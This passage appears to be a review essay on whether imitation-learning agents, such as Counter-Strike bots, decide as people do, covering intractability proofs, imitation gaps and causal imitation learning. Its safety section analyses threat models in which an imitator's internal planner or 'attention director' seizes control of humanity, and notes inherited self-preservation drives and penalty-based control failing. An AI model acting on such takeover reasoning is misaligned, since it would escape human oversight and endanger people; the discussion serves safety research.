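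Yudkowsky and the defenders of contravariance draw opposite conclusions from the difficulty of the task. Cao and Yamins say that a hard task has few solutions, so two systems that solve it are probably alike. Yudkowsky says that predicting people is so hard that the human way of thinking can't do it. Both can be right, because Cao and Yamins's principle applies to systems with the same task, and playing a game is a different task from predicting a player. Yudkowsky's conclusion seems right for a near-perfect predictor, and Christiano accepts it. But for an agent that still predicts people imperfectly, copying their steps may be the best method it can find, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't make a different process likely in that agent.

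*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023), a post from the same forum, gives an everyday example of predicting an output without sharing the process that produces it. A programmer can predict the output of a short piece of Python code without translating it into machine instructions and executing them one at a time, as the computer does. The post also suggests that a model may make human-like errors simply because it and an inattentive person are about equally good at a task, and the two can go wrong for unrelated reasons. That would explain similar error rates, but it would be less convincing if both kept making the same unusual errors on the same items.

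### From a shared output to a shared mechanism

A commenter replied to the post about language models with a list of more than a dozen papers, most of them comparing such models with human brains. Many of the papers found that a model's internal activity predicts brain activity. This differs from a match in behavior, but it raises the same problem of inference.

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argue that researchers commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent when they conclude that a model works as people do because its outputs match theirs. A model that works as people do should produce matching outputs, but something else could also produce the match. *On Fallacies in Neuroscience* gives a simple example of a similar mistake. Even if a region of the brain becomes active whenever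 someone is afraid, activity there doesn't prove that a person is afraid, since the sound of a child laughing might activate it too.

*Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* explains that a model closely resembling the brain should be able to mimic its activity, so failure to mimic it counts against the resemblance. But a good match doesn't establish that the model works like the brain. For example, features from a model trained to predict the next word may fit brain recordings well, but this doesn't prove that the brain is predicting the next word.

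In one case, a model matched human brain activity without the process that seemed to explain it. Ding and colleagues played people simple sentences at a steady pace, with four words a second, a phrase every half second and a new sentence every second. They found brain activity at all three rates, which suggested that the listeners' brains were assembling words into phrases and sentences. Frank and Yang then reproduced the pattern with word2vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers. Their model didn't represent sentences, and the pattern arose because similar kinds of words recurred at regular intervals. *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* also warns against concluding from such a model that the brain doesn't represent sentences either.

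Guest and Martin's point is that a match isn't proof of a human-like process, but it can still be evidence of one. Scientists often affirm the consequent when they check a theory's predictions and become more confident if they come true. How much more confident they should be depends on the likelihood ratio, which the rules of deduction don't supply. The valid inference, from a mismatch to a different process, is also less secure in practice, because an agent with a human-like process may fail a test by chance or because it plays worse than the people in the comparison. So the logical point, like Block's machine, establishes that an agent could match people's behavior through a different process.

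### Is human behavior too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) go much further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, arguing that learning from data to behave like a person is computationally intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. If they are right, any AI system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, and one that appears to is a "decoy".

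Their argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of human behavior in different situations, free of errors and bias. She can use any learning method, including those not yet invented, and she knows that a suitable program exists. The program $A$ has to fit within a fixed amount of memory. It also has to satisfy a very modest standard, and her method needs only a small chance of finding one that does:

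$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $s$ is a situation drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}_n$, and $n$ measures how much information is needed to describe $s$. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviors, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviors a person might show in $s$. If $B$ contains 10 behaviors and $B_s$ contains 2 of them, a program that acts at random will choose one that a person might show 20% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat that rate by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too fast.

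The proof works by contradiction. In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved the intractability of a problem that van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance. A source supplies strings of digits, each labeled 0 or 1. The task is to determine whether some small, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no small program does appreciably better than a coin toss. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method. We could give it the labeled strings as if they were situations and behaviors, test the resulting program on fresh strings, and repeat this several times. If the best program beat chance, a perfect one would have to exist. Otherwise, there would almost certainly be no perfect program. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast method.

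Van Rooij and colleagues accept that current systems can seem very human, but they say anyone who finds a system human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. If correct, this would undermine the premise that agents match people at all.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The proof requires a method that can learn from any source of examples that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behavior is one particular source, and it is highly structured. For instance, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess. The proof shows that for any given method there are sources it can't learn from, which computer scientists have long known, but it doesn't show that human behavior is one of them.

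Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behavior in the proof with the labels in ImageNet. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that networks can't learn to classify those photographs, yet they have done so since 2012. It would even show that a network can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Networks learn these tasks because their design suits the structure of the data, and the proof doesn't take the structure of human behavior into account.

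Someone might try to repair the proof by finding human behavior that is unlearnable. People can carry out complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message with a secret key, and a learner that never sees the key can't predict the result. Guerzhoy replies that this is hardly an interesting failure. People also need pen and paper for most long calculations, and if the data include what they write down, learning may become much easier.

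Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either the standard assumption that certain problems have no fast solution is wrong, or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. The argument is less persuasive as an answer to van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution didn't work by learning from records of human behavior.

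Because of the gap in the proof, the theorem gives us no reason to think imitation agents must fail to match people, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behavior is learnable. Even if an agent did match people by Dr. Ingenia's standard, that wouldn't show how the agent works, because the formula covers only the behavior a program selects. Van Rooij and colleagues note that many programs might behave in a sufficiently human way while differing from human cognition. This point doesn't depend on the theorem, but it shows only that such programs are possible, not that training is likely to find one.

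## The view that behavior is enough, whatever produces it

Someone who builds or regulates an imitation agent may not care how it decides. On this view, an agent that does what a person would do is good enough, even if nothing inside it resembles human thinking. People who hold this view can accept everything Block's table machine shows about how behavior is produced. They still have to say how wide a range of situations the agent must match human behavior in, and a philosopher, a game developer and an AI safety researcher need very different answers.

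### Turing's question and Dennett's

Alan Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by asking whether machines can think, then replaced that question with whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation. He expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. He thought it a strong objection that a machine might think very differently from people and so fail the test unfairly, but said this needn't trouble us if a machine passes. So he didn't require a successful machine to think as people do.

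The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Konigsberg (2026) recounts in *Beyond Behavior* that Turing answered that by this standard we could be sure a machine thinks only by being the machine. We can't check other people's inner states that way either.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied a similar idea to beliefs and reasons. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. We could calculate what its circuits will do or work through its program. Or we could assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and look for the best move. He called this last method the intentional stance, and it is usually the only practical one for a human opponent. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts its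 behavior in a wide range of cases, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs.

In the corridor, we can predict the person and the coordinate-reading bot equally well by assuming that each thinks an enemy is close and doesn't want to be shot. By Dennett's standard, both turn round for that reason. The intentional stance can still distinguish agents that perceive different things or respond to different cues. For example, someone who also assumes that the bot hears footsteps will wrongly expect it to turn less often when the sound is muted. The stance leaves out only the computation that leads from what an agent perceives to what it chooses.

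### What a game developer needs

A game developer usually wants the effects of human decisions, such as an opponent that players can surprise or simulated matches that show whether a new map is fair. A bot like MLMove, which imitates how professionals move in the shooting game Counter-Strike, can provide these without remembering or worrying as a professional does. Modeling memory and worry would take work and computing time, and players might never notice the difference.

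Suppose, though, that the developer of the corridor game adds a way to walk silently. Human players now miss more approaching enemies, but the bot turns as often as before, and players complain that it can see through walls. The developer can make the bot ignore the coordinates of anyone walking silently, but that fixes only the case players complained about.

Konigsberg accepts that engineers need to know only that a system works, as long as they use it in the conditions they tested. In other conditions they need to know something about the process, because processes that behave alike in testing may behave differently elsewhere. That seems right, and it makes the developer's indifference to the process reasonable for a finished game with few surprises, but less so for a game that changes every month.

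### The safety argument

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very likely not take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell from a person, but imitation training is meant to make imitators indistinguishable from people. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn as much reward as possible, is meant to produce competence instead. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to treat the two kinds of system differently.

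They answer six objections, most of which describe some part of the imitator taking over its behavior for ends of its own. Two of these come from Yudkowsky. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), he argued that even a machine built only to answer questions needs goals in order to decide how to think. Cohen and Hutter turn this into an argument about imitators, which they call the attention director argument:

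1. To imitate people, a system must predict what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and what to think about.
3. Whatever part of the system makes those decisions has a goal, namely an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are easiest to achieve by first taking control of humanity and its resources.
5. The attention director will realize this and do so.

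Cohen and Hutter reply that the fourth step is doubtful because accurate prediction is a short-term goal, but they object mainly to the fifth. The attention director's choices have only ever affected the computation around it, until the prediction comes out. It can explain all its experience with a model of that computation alone. A model in which its choices also change things on Earth is more complicated and explains nothing more, so the director is unlikely to adopt one.

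To choose between actions, an agent must know what would follow from the ones it doesn't take. A critic might say that a system that predicts people must already understand the Earth, including the computer it runs on. But Cohen and Hutter point out that even a perfect description of the Earth includes only the actions that the attention director takes. The attention director would have to learn separately how its possible choices connect to the outside world, without ever having observed such a connection.

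This is a good reply for a policy trained on a fixed set of recordings. A cloned player does learn from the recordings what happens after each key press, but those are effects on the game. The reply still depends on a hard-to-check guess about which model would be simpler for a network. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), including Cohen, propose a further precaution in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train a predictor on fixed data and never reward it for the consequences of its predictions. They argue that a dangerous predictor would then be very unlikely, because it would have to make coordinated errors across many questions. They concede that a hidden goal-seeking process in the network's weights remains a concern.

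### A planner inside the imitator

Yudkowsky's other objection is the rational subroutine argument. In a 2023 post, he said that anything able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning must contain the ability to do such reasoning. In Cohen and Hutter's version, the part that reasons then finds that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends, and takes control.

They reply that this confuses human planning, which is fairly good but a bit lazy, with planning that uses every resource in reach. Predicting people doesn't require the second kind. The argument also leaves out the step between making a plan and carrying it out. Suppose the planner works out how someone with a keyboard, an email account and some money could get computers manufactured. Its output is a list of keystrokes, and no computers get made unless something sends the emails and spends the money. A planner would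 be more dangerous if its task were to choose what to write into the memory of the machine it runs on, because finishing the plan would then carry it out. Imitating human planning doesn't involve that task.

The second reply is weaker for agents than for systems that only predict. When a cloned player predicts a key press, the game executes it, so the plan is carried out one step at a time. For these agents, the argument depends mainly on the first reply, that the plan is one a person would make.

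Later training could also change what the planning ability is used for. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that leading language models are not pure imitators. Developers start with a predictive model and then apply reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from it. Cohen and colleagues show that this penalty may fail to control an advanced agent, even when the original model predicts a trustworthy person's behavior. The safety argument therefore doesn't extend to most language models now in use.

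Cohen and Hutter begin with behavior, but their replies to Yudkowsky are about the process that produces it. Nobody can watch what an imitator does when it has the chance to take over the world, so they have to discuss what a subroutine could learn and what its plans connect to. They therefore hold a less pure version of the view than the game developer does.

### How much behavior has to match?

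When Cohen and Hutter's paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that people have never controlled all of humanity because they couldn't, so we have "zero data" on what they would do with such power. Another commenter replied that most people have little desire for extreme wealth or power, and that almost nobody would want extinction. The first commenter agreed about extinction but thought that well over 1% of people would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they could. Neither could cite a record of such a choice. When no human has faced a situation, there is no human behavior for an imitator to copy directly or for an observer to compare with the imitator's.

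Imitators might reach such situations, because copying people doesn't necessarily limit a system to human abilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that these systems learn from almost all written text rather than from one person, and could combine that knowledge with faster search and the ability to copy themselves. Bengio and colleagues add that imitation may pass on human drives, including self-preservation. An imitation could therefore be dangerous because it is accurate. Human-like motives should reassure us only as much as we would trust people with the same powers.

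A mathematical guarantee can replace some of the testing in one special setting, where the imitator can ask the person it imitates to choose the next action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies an imitator that considers several plausible models of that person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. It asks with the remaining probability. Suppose a guard can either turn round or stay put, and one model gives turning a probability of 70% while another gives it 60%. The imitator then turns with probability 60%, stays put with probability 30% and asks with probability 10%.

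The 2022 paper's main result is that if an event would have been unlikely with the person acting throughout, there is a limit on how likely it can be with the imitator acting instead. The imitator's requests for help also quickly become rare. This holds whatever computation the imitator uses, so it is very strong support for the behavioral view. But the person's real policy has to be among the models the imitator considers, and unlike this imitator, an ordinary cloned player never asks for help.

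Without a guarantee, someone has to test the agent, but tests cover a limited range of situations. If an agent behaves like a person throughout 10,000 independent rounds, we can be 95% confident that it behaves otherwise in fewer than about 0.03% of rounds of the same kind. We learn little about other kinds. Suppose a game has 20 features, such as sound and fog, that can each be on or off. There are about a million combinations, and testing each for 100 one-minute rounds would take roughly 200 years of play. People would also have to play the same rounds to provide human behavior for comparison.

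The result also depends on who is checking. An opponent might take the corridor bot for a person all evening, while a tester who can mute the sound would soon identify it as a bot. Players can judge whether a bot is fun to play against, but the safety argument requires a judge who can examine situations too rare or too dangerous to stage. Bengio and colleagues say their own central training requirement is difficult to certify from a system's outward behavior.

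### Did AI evaluation inherit Turing's assumption?

Konigsberg argues that in choosing his test, Turing also decided that only behavior would count as evidence of intelligence, and that AI researchers have built that decision into their benchmarks ever since. A score of 86% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects, shows that a model answers such questions well. Researchers often go on to say that the model understands language, but that is a claim about process and needs separate evidence. Konigsberg compares this reliance on behavior with psychology before the late 1950s, when behaviorists refused to discuss what happened between stimulus and response.

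One of Konigsberg's examples is a 2023 study in which Shi and colleagues (not the group that studied converging networks) added an irrelevant sentence to grade-school mathematics problems. In some conditions, the models' scores fell by more than 20 percentage points, although the correct answers hadn't changed. Konigsberg takes this as a sign that the models were matching problems to ones they had seen. But irrelevant numbers can mislead people too, so we would need human scores on the altered problems to learn whether the models differed from people.

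The charge is fair against fixed benchmarks but too broad against behavior in general. Adding a sentence and watching the score fall is a behavioral test that Turing's judge could have run. Konigsberg's best example from psychology is also a behavioral test. In 1971, Shepard and Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object. People took about a second longer for every 60 degrees between the two orientations, which suggested that they were rotating one object in their minds. Behavior revealed the process because the experimenters varied the angle and timed the answers.

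Someone who thinks behavior is enough can accept all of this and ask for better tests. The three views on what resemblance shows nearly agree about an agent that matches people under every possible change to its situation. Such an agent would respond to the same cues as people, and it couldn't be using information that they lack, because changing only that information would change its behavior but not theirs. Only the computation could still differ. That difference would matter to a psychologist, and to Block, but a game developer could ignore it. A safety researcher could mostly ignore it too, unless someone planned to train the agent further, since two systems that behave identically now may respond differently to training.

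## Whether the agent has the same information as a person

An imitation agent rarely gets the same information as the people it copies. A game server stores every player's position as numbers, which take much less computing power to process than images, so a bot that has to run on limited computing power often receives more information than any player can see. An agent that plays from video usually receives less than a player, because its images are scaled down and it gets no sound. In both cases, the agent's action statistics can look human even when it decides very differently from a person.

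### A bot that receives every player's position

Durst, Xie and colleagues trained MLMove on 123 hours of professional play (*Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players*, 2024). MLMove plays a practice mode of Counter-Strike in which up to three defenders guard a bomb for 40 seconds while up to four attackers try to disarm it. Eight times a second, a network receives each player's position and team, the bomb's location and the time left. For each player, it outputs a probability for each of 97 movement commands. The commands are to stand still or to move in one of 16 directions at one of three speeds, with or without a jump. Hand-written rules control aiming and shooting.

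The network's input covers every living player on both teams, including enemies behind walls that a person couldn't see. But the game's logs don't record sounds or what teammates told each other. To make up for this, the researchers added features such as how recently each player saw an enemy and how recently an enemy might have seen that player.

In a 2024 Stanford dissertation on the bot, Durst explains that these visibility features go back five seconds. They show that some enemy was in view, but not which one, and the network receives them in addition to the hidden positions. Durst didn't add a filter to stop a player's movement from depending on enemies the player couldn't know about, because real players also learn about hidden enemies from teammates, sounds and their opponents' habits. Durst thought this was too complicated to capture in hand-written rules.

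To compare the bot with people, Durst and colleagues had copies of MLMove play each other from the starting positions of 1,430 professional rounds. They did the same with two rule-based bots: RuleMove, which a skilled player developed over several months, and GameBot, which comes with the game. They then measured the earth mover's distance between each bot's play and the human record. If we picture the time that players spend in each place as piles of earth on a map, this distance is the least work it takes to reshape one set of piles into the other:

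$$\text{EMD}(P, Q) = \min_{f} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, d_{ij}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the share of the earth that moves from place $i$ to place $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The moves must use all the earth in $P$ and produce exactly the piles in $Q$. Suppose people spend 60% of their time at the bomb and 40% at a door ten steps away, while a bot spends 50% at each. A tenth of the earth has to move ten steps, so the distance between the two distributions is 1.

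In the results below, a lower number means closer to human play. The units differ from row to row.

| | MLMove | RuleMove | GameBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where players spend their time | 8.2 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| Where players stand when they make a kill | 6.7 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| How long players survive | 4.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Shots per kill | 2.1 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

MLMove is much closer to people than the other bots on three of the four measures. But GameBot comes closest on survival, even though it is the least human in where it goes. So a bot can match people very closely on one statistic while playing quite unlike them.

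MLMove's players survive too long. Durst and colleagues attribute this to saving, a strategy in which professionals who expect to lose a round hide to improve their chances of winning later ones. The training data includes this behavior, but the practice mode has no later rounds to save for.

The researchers also asked 15 people, from novices to players of the highest rank, to watch videos of eight rounds. Each round came in four versions, one with recorded professionals and one with each bot, and the judges ranked the versions by how well the movement matched what they expected of people. Durst estimates from the rankings that a judge would find MLMove more human than RuleMove 74% of the time, and more human than the professionals 11% of the time.

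The judges watched from above, with the walls made transparent, so they could see every player but couldn't easily tell what each player could see or hear. This view is good for assessing teamwork but poor for catching a bot that reacts to enemies it shouldn't know about. An opponent in the game would be better placed to notice, but when experts played with and against the bots, they said they were too absorbed in the game to judge how the others moved.

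The position statistics have a similar weakness. A bot that retreats from a silent enemy behind a wall leaves the same path on a map as one that retreats from an enemy in plain view. So the results show that MLMove goes where professionals go, but not whether it uses information that professionals lacked. Durst and colleagues write that networks of this type can imitate the effect of human decisions without modeling the steps that led to them, and they don't claim that MLMove decides as people do.

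One of their experiments comes close to testing this. When they changed the network so that no player's movement could depend on the other players' entries, the distance for time spent rose from 8.2 to 10.3. So the network does use information about other players, but this version removed information about teammates, visible enemies and hidden enemies together. Removing only the hidden enemies would be more informative. Another good test would be to change only the position of a silent enemy behind a wall and see whether the movement probabilities change. Durst's software can already place players wherever a tester wants them.

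### Copying someone who knew more

Durst argues that MLMove won't use the positions of hidden enemies to gain an inhuman advantage, because it learns to imitate rather than to win. This is partly convincing, since a network that reacted to every hidden enemy would predict the professionals' movements badly. But MLMove also lacks some information the professionals had, such as the sound of footsteps, and missing information causes other problems.

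In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) study agents that copy a demonstrator who had information the agents lack. They call the resulting difference between agent and demonstrator the imitation gap, and illustrate it with a game called Poisoned Doors. In a version with four doors, the first always hides a reward of 1 but opens only with a secret code, which never changes. The other three open freely. In each round, one of these three, chosen at random, hides a reward of 2, and the other two each hide a penalty of 2.

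A demonstrator who knows where the good door is opens it every time and earns 2. Without that knowledge, the best anyone can do is learn the code and earn 1. A clone of the informed demonstrator does neither. To the clone all the rounds look alike, and the demonstrator seems to open each free door a third of the time. The clone learns to do the same, which earns it on average

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-2) \approx -0.67$$

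With $N$ doors the average is $-2(N-3)/(N-1)$, so a clone facing 11 doors would lose 1.6 per round.

Training pushes the clone away from the better choice, because the demonstrator never touches the coded door. The clone's penalty is 1.10 per round if it gives each free door a probability of a third, but 3.40 if it chooses the coded door 90% of the time and divides the rest equally among the free doors. More recordings wouldn't change this. Practicing for rewards afterwards might not help either, because the clone would have to guess the code, and a six-digit code has a million possibilities.

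The clone opens every door exactly as often as the demonstrator does, but its choice of door is no longer connected to what is behind it. Comparing how often each door is opened can't detect this difference.

Weihs and colleagues prove that this averaging is general. If the network is flexible enough, the best clone follows

$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{demonstrator}}(a \mid s) \mid o\right]$$

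where $s$ is the full situation and $o$ is the part of it that the clone observes. When several situations look the same to the clone, the only action frequencies it can match are the averages over all of them.

MLMove probably averages in this way too. In Counter-Strike, running makes noise and walking doesn't, but the network's input includes players' positions and not their speeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when an enemy approaches behind a wall, professionals retreat from 80% of runners and 20% of walkers, and that runners and walkers are equally common. A network that can't tell them apart would retreat from 50% of each. Its overall retreat rate would match the professionals', which supports Durst's argument up to a point. But it would retreat from walkers two and a half times as often as the professionals do, which a player trying to sneak up on it could reasonably consider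 an inhuman advantage.

A demonstrator who already has the information also never shows how to get it. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) imagine a robot that learns to pick fruit by imitating people, who leave a fruit on the branch if it feels too hard. The robot has no sense of touch, so it should look at a fruit that might be unripe from all sides. The people never needed to do that, so the robot has no example to copy.

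They calculate the loss in a version of a classic puzzle, where opening one door earns gold worth 10 and opening another releases a tiger and loses 100. A demonstrator who knows where the gold is always goes straight to it, so a clone without that knowledge opens a door at random and loses 45 on average. Listening at the doors first reduces the payoff by only 1. If listening always revealed the tiger, an agent that listened would earn 9, ignoring the small discount for delay.

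Missing information can keep an agent from acting as a person in its place would. Someone playing a shooting game with the sound off would probably look over their shoulder more. An agent that can't hear, but was trained to imitate players who could, has no examples of people doing this. It therefore looks around about as often as those players did, but at the wrong moments.

Both groups respond by having the agent copy less. Weihs and colleagues let it imitate where it can reproduce the demonstrator's choices and learn from rewards elsewhere. Vuorio and colleagues have it infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and combine this with an assumption about how heavily exploring should be penalized. An agent trained in either way might act more like a person who lacks the same information than a pure imitator would, even though its actions match the recorded human actions less closely.

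### When missing information does no harm

Missing information doesn't always spoil a copy. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when an agent can match a demonstrator's results without observing everything the demonstrator used. They start from a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. Let $X$ be the action, $Y$ the result, and $Z$ some set of features that the agent observes. Delete the arrows that lead out of $X$. The agent can match the demonstrator's results if, in the diagram that remains, $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$:

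$$(Y \perp X \mid Z)_{G_{\underline{X}}}$$

Roughly, this means that once we know $Z$, nothing else influences both the person's choice and how well it turns out. If such a $Z$ exists, the agent only has to take each action as often as people do given $Z$. If no such $Z$ exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee that any way of copying will work, though more detailed knowledge of the data sometimes can.

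The paper's example is a drone that films cars on a highway. It records speeds and positions but not the tail lights, which drivers watch. The lights affect both the driver's choice and whether that choice was right, so the condition fails. In a toy version where each variable has only two values, the human driver always succeeds and the clone succeeds half the time. If the lights affected the driver's choice but not the result, the clone would do as well as the driver.

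*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) gives the example of a driver who looks ahead and responds to the horns of cars behind and to the side. A self-driving system learns from recordings of this driver but has no microphone. If its cameras cover the front, back and side, it can work out from the traffic when a horn would sound, and it drives as well as the person. Without the side camera, it succeeds only half the time in this example, whatever policy it follows.

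The system with all its cameras takes the same action as the driver every time, but it responds to the positions of the cars, while the driver responds to the sound of a horn. If someone honked by mistake, only the driver would react. So an agent can satisfy the condition, match a person's results perfectly, and still use different information to decide.

*RAIL* (2026) gives a stricter condition that guarantees a student can match its teacher's actions as well as its results. Given what the student observes, the teacher's action must not depend on the teacher's extra observations. If two situations look the same to the student but the teacher acts differently in them, the student can't avoid some error. In a long task, even small errors can add up through covariate shift.

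Long tasks also complicate the causal condition. Kumor and colleagues show that an agent can sometimes use a later action to make up for an earlier, unavoidable mistake. But copying can also fail even when each action seems safe to copy on its own. A person's first action may depend on something hidden from the agent, and their second action may fit only because of that dependence. The agent's first action lacks that dependence, so the same second action no longer fits. Applying the condition also requires the causal diagram, which would be very hard to draw for a Counter-Strike match.

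### Recovering what the recording left out

An agent with a memory can infer some of what it wasn't shown. If a player has just stopped and backed away from a door, they probably heard something, even if the recording has no sound. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) therefore aim for a policy that averages over what the hidden information could be, given the whole history. The history may leave much less uncertainty about that information than the present moment alone.

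They warn that plain cloning won't find this policy if the recorded actions also contain noise that neither the expert nor the agent observes. For example, experts set profit margins on airline tickets using what they know about the season and coming events, and changes in operating costs then shift the actual prices. The dataset contains neither the experts' knowledge nor the costs. A clone that learns from recent prices will treat shifts caused by costs as if the experts had chosen them.

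Shao and colleagues deal with this by using history old enough to be unrelated to the current noise. They look for a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\right] = 0$$

where $a_t$ is the recorded action, $h_t$ is the history up to the present, and $k$ is the number of steps after which the noise has faded. Given the older history, the differences between the recorded actions and the policy's actions must average out to zero. The method did better than earlier ones in simulated tasks, but it assumes that the noise is simply added to the expert's action and that someone knows roughly how long it lasts.

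Adding more history mostly made MLMove's results worse. When Durst and colleagues added earlier positions to its input, the distance for time spent rose from 8.2 to 11.8 and the distance for survival rose from 4.9 to 7.7. They attribute this to the copycat problem, the tendency of clones to repeat their recent actions. Leaving history out also caused problems. Expert judges noticed that MLMove's players jittered back and forth and rechecked areas they had already cleared. Durst and colleagues attribute the jitter to the missing history, and we would expect rechecking from a player that can't remember having looked.

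Other recent work changes the demonstrator instead. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) uses a grid world in which a teacher program sees all eight surrounding squares and the student sees only the three in the direction it faces. The teacher's fastest route involves no turning. A student that copied it would walk into obstacles it couldn't see, so the teacher has to change its behavior to something the student can imitate. *Racing the Clock* (2026) varies the teacher's information, comparing lessons from a planner that is given an object's location with lessons from one that has to search room by room.

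Researchers can't retrain human players like this, but they could record people playing with the agent's handicap, for example with the sound off. The recordings would show how people cope without hearing, including how often they look behind them.

### Small screens, missing sound and fast hands

Agents that play from pixels avoid MLMove's unfair view of the map. Pearce and Zhu trained an earlier Counter-Strike agent to act from the screen image, mainly using 95 hours of play from public servers. It played about as well as the game's medium-difficulty bot, in a style they describe as humanlike. Such an agent can't see through walls, but it also can't hear footsteps, as human players can.

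The agent may also see a much smaller picture than a player does. The Minecraft agent that Baker and colleagues trained received frames of 128 by 128 pixels. An archer 20 pixels wide on an ordinary 1,920-pixel-wide screen would shrink to little more than one pixel. People who shot back at distant archers would seem to do so for no visible reason, and an agent trained to copy them could only learn an average of what they did with and without an archer there.

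*Autonomous Agents for Complex Simulations* (Togelius, 2025) describes a shooting-game agent with simulated senses. Grids of 15 by 15 sensors, concentrated around the center of its view, detect walls, enemies, teammates and smoke. Directional sound sensors detect footsteps, shots, grenades and the beeping of the bomb, and the agent takes in 64 time steps at once. These senses give it information far closer to a player's than a silent picture or a full list of positions would. The information still isn't the same, because a separate grid for enemies means the agent doesn't have to recognize a half-hidden figure, and the sound sensors give it the distance to a noise, which a person has to judge by ear.

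Designers also have to decide how fast an agent may act. The best-known limits are those on AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, which learned first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. The version that beat two professionals, in matches made public in January 2019, took about 280 actions a minute on average, fewer than its opponents, but its rate briefly rose to well over 1,000 in battles. It could also see everything visible on the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. Later that year, DeepMind made AlphaStar use a camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. It still ranked above 99.8% of human players, so it didn't need superhuman speed to play at that level.

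OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2 by playing against itself, also received everything its team could see all at once, as a long list of numbers. Before a public match in August 2018, OpenAI raised its reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds and reported no sign that this changed how it played.

AlphaStar's average speed did not show its bursts of faster actions, and MLMove's position statistics could similarly fail to show its reactions to enemies behind walls. Limiting how often an agent acts is also different from limiting how fast it reacts. MLMove chooses its movements every 125 milliseconds, an interval that Durst says matches human reaction times. But each choice depends on the state of the game at that instant. An event happens on average about 62 milliseconds before the next choice, and the network takes 8 milliseconds to run, so the bot could respond in about 70 milliseconds,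 while a person needs around 200.

Imitation makes such fast responses less likely, because the professionals in the logs didn't react that fast. But without a memory, the network may not distinguish an enemy who has just come round a corner from one who has been standing there for a second. It would then react to both at an average rate, too quickly to the new arrival and too slowly to the other.

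### Equal conditions before comparison

The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that we should make conditions as equal as possible before concluding that people and machines work differently. Competence is what a system knows or can compute, and performance is what it does in particular conditions. Two systems with the same competence can perform differently because of their eyes, their hands or the way someone asked the question.

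Image-recognition networks can misclassify a photograph after changes too faint for people to see. This difference between networks and people may be less deep than it looks, since it may be partly due to human eyes not picking up the changes. Firestone recommended giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and adapting tasks so that both can show what they know. Elsayed and colleagues had limited people by flashing altered pictures at them for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations, designed to fool networks, then pushed people toward some of the same errors. In experiments by Zhou and Firestone, people chose from a set of labels, as a network does, instead of describing a strange picture freely. They could often pick the label that the network had given it.

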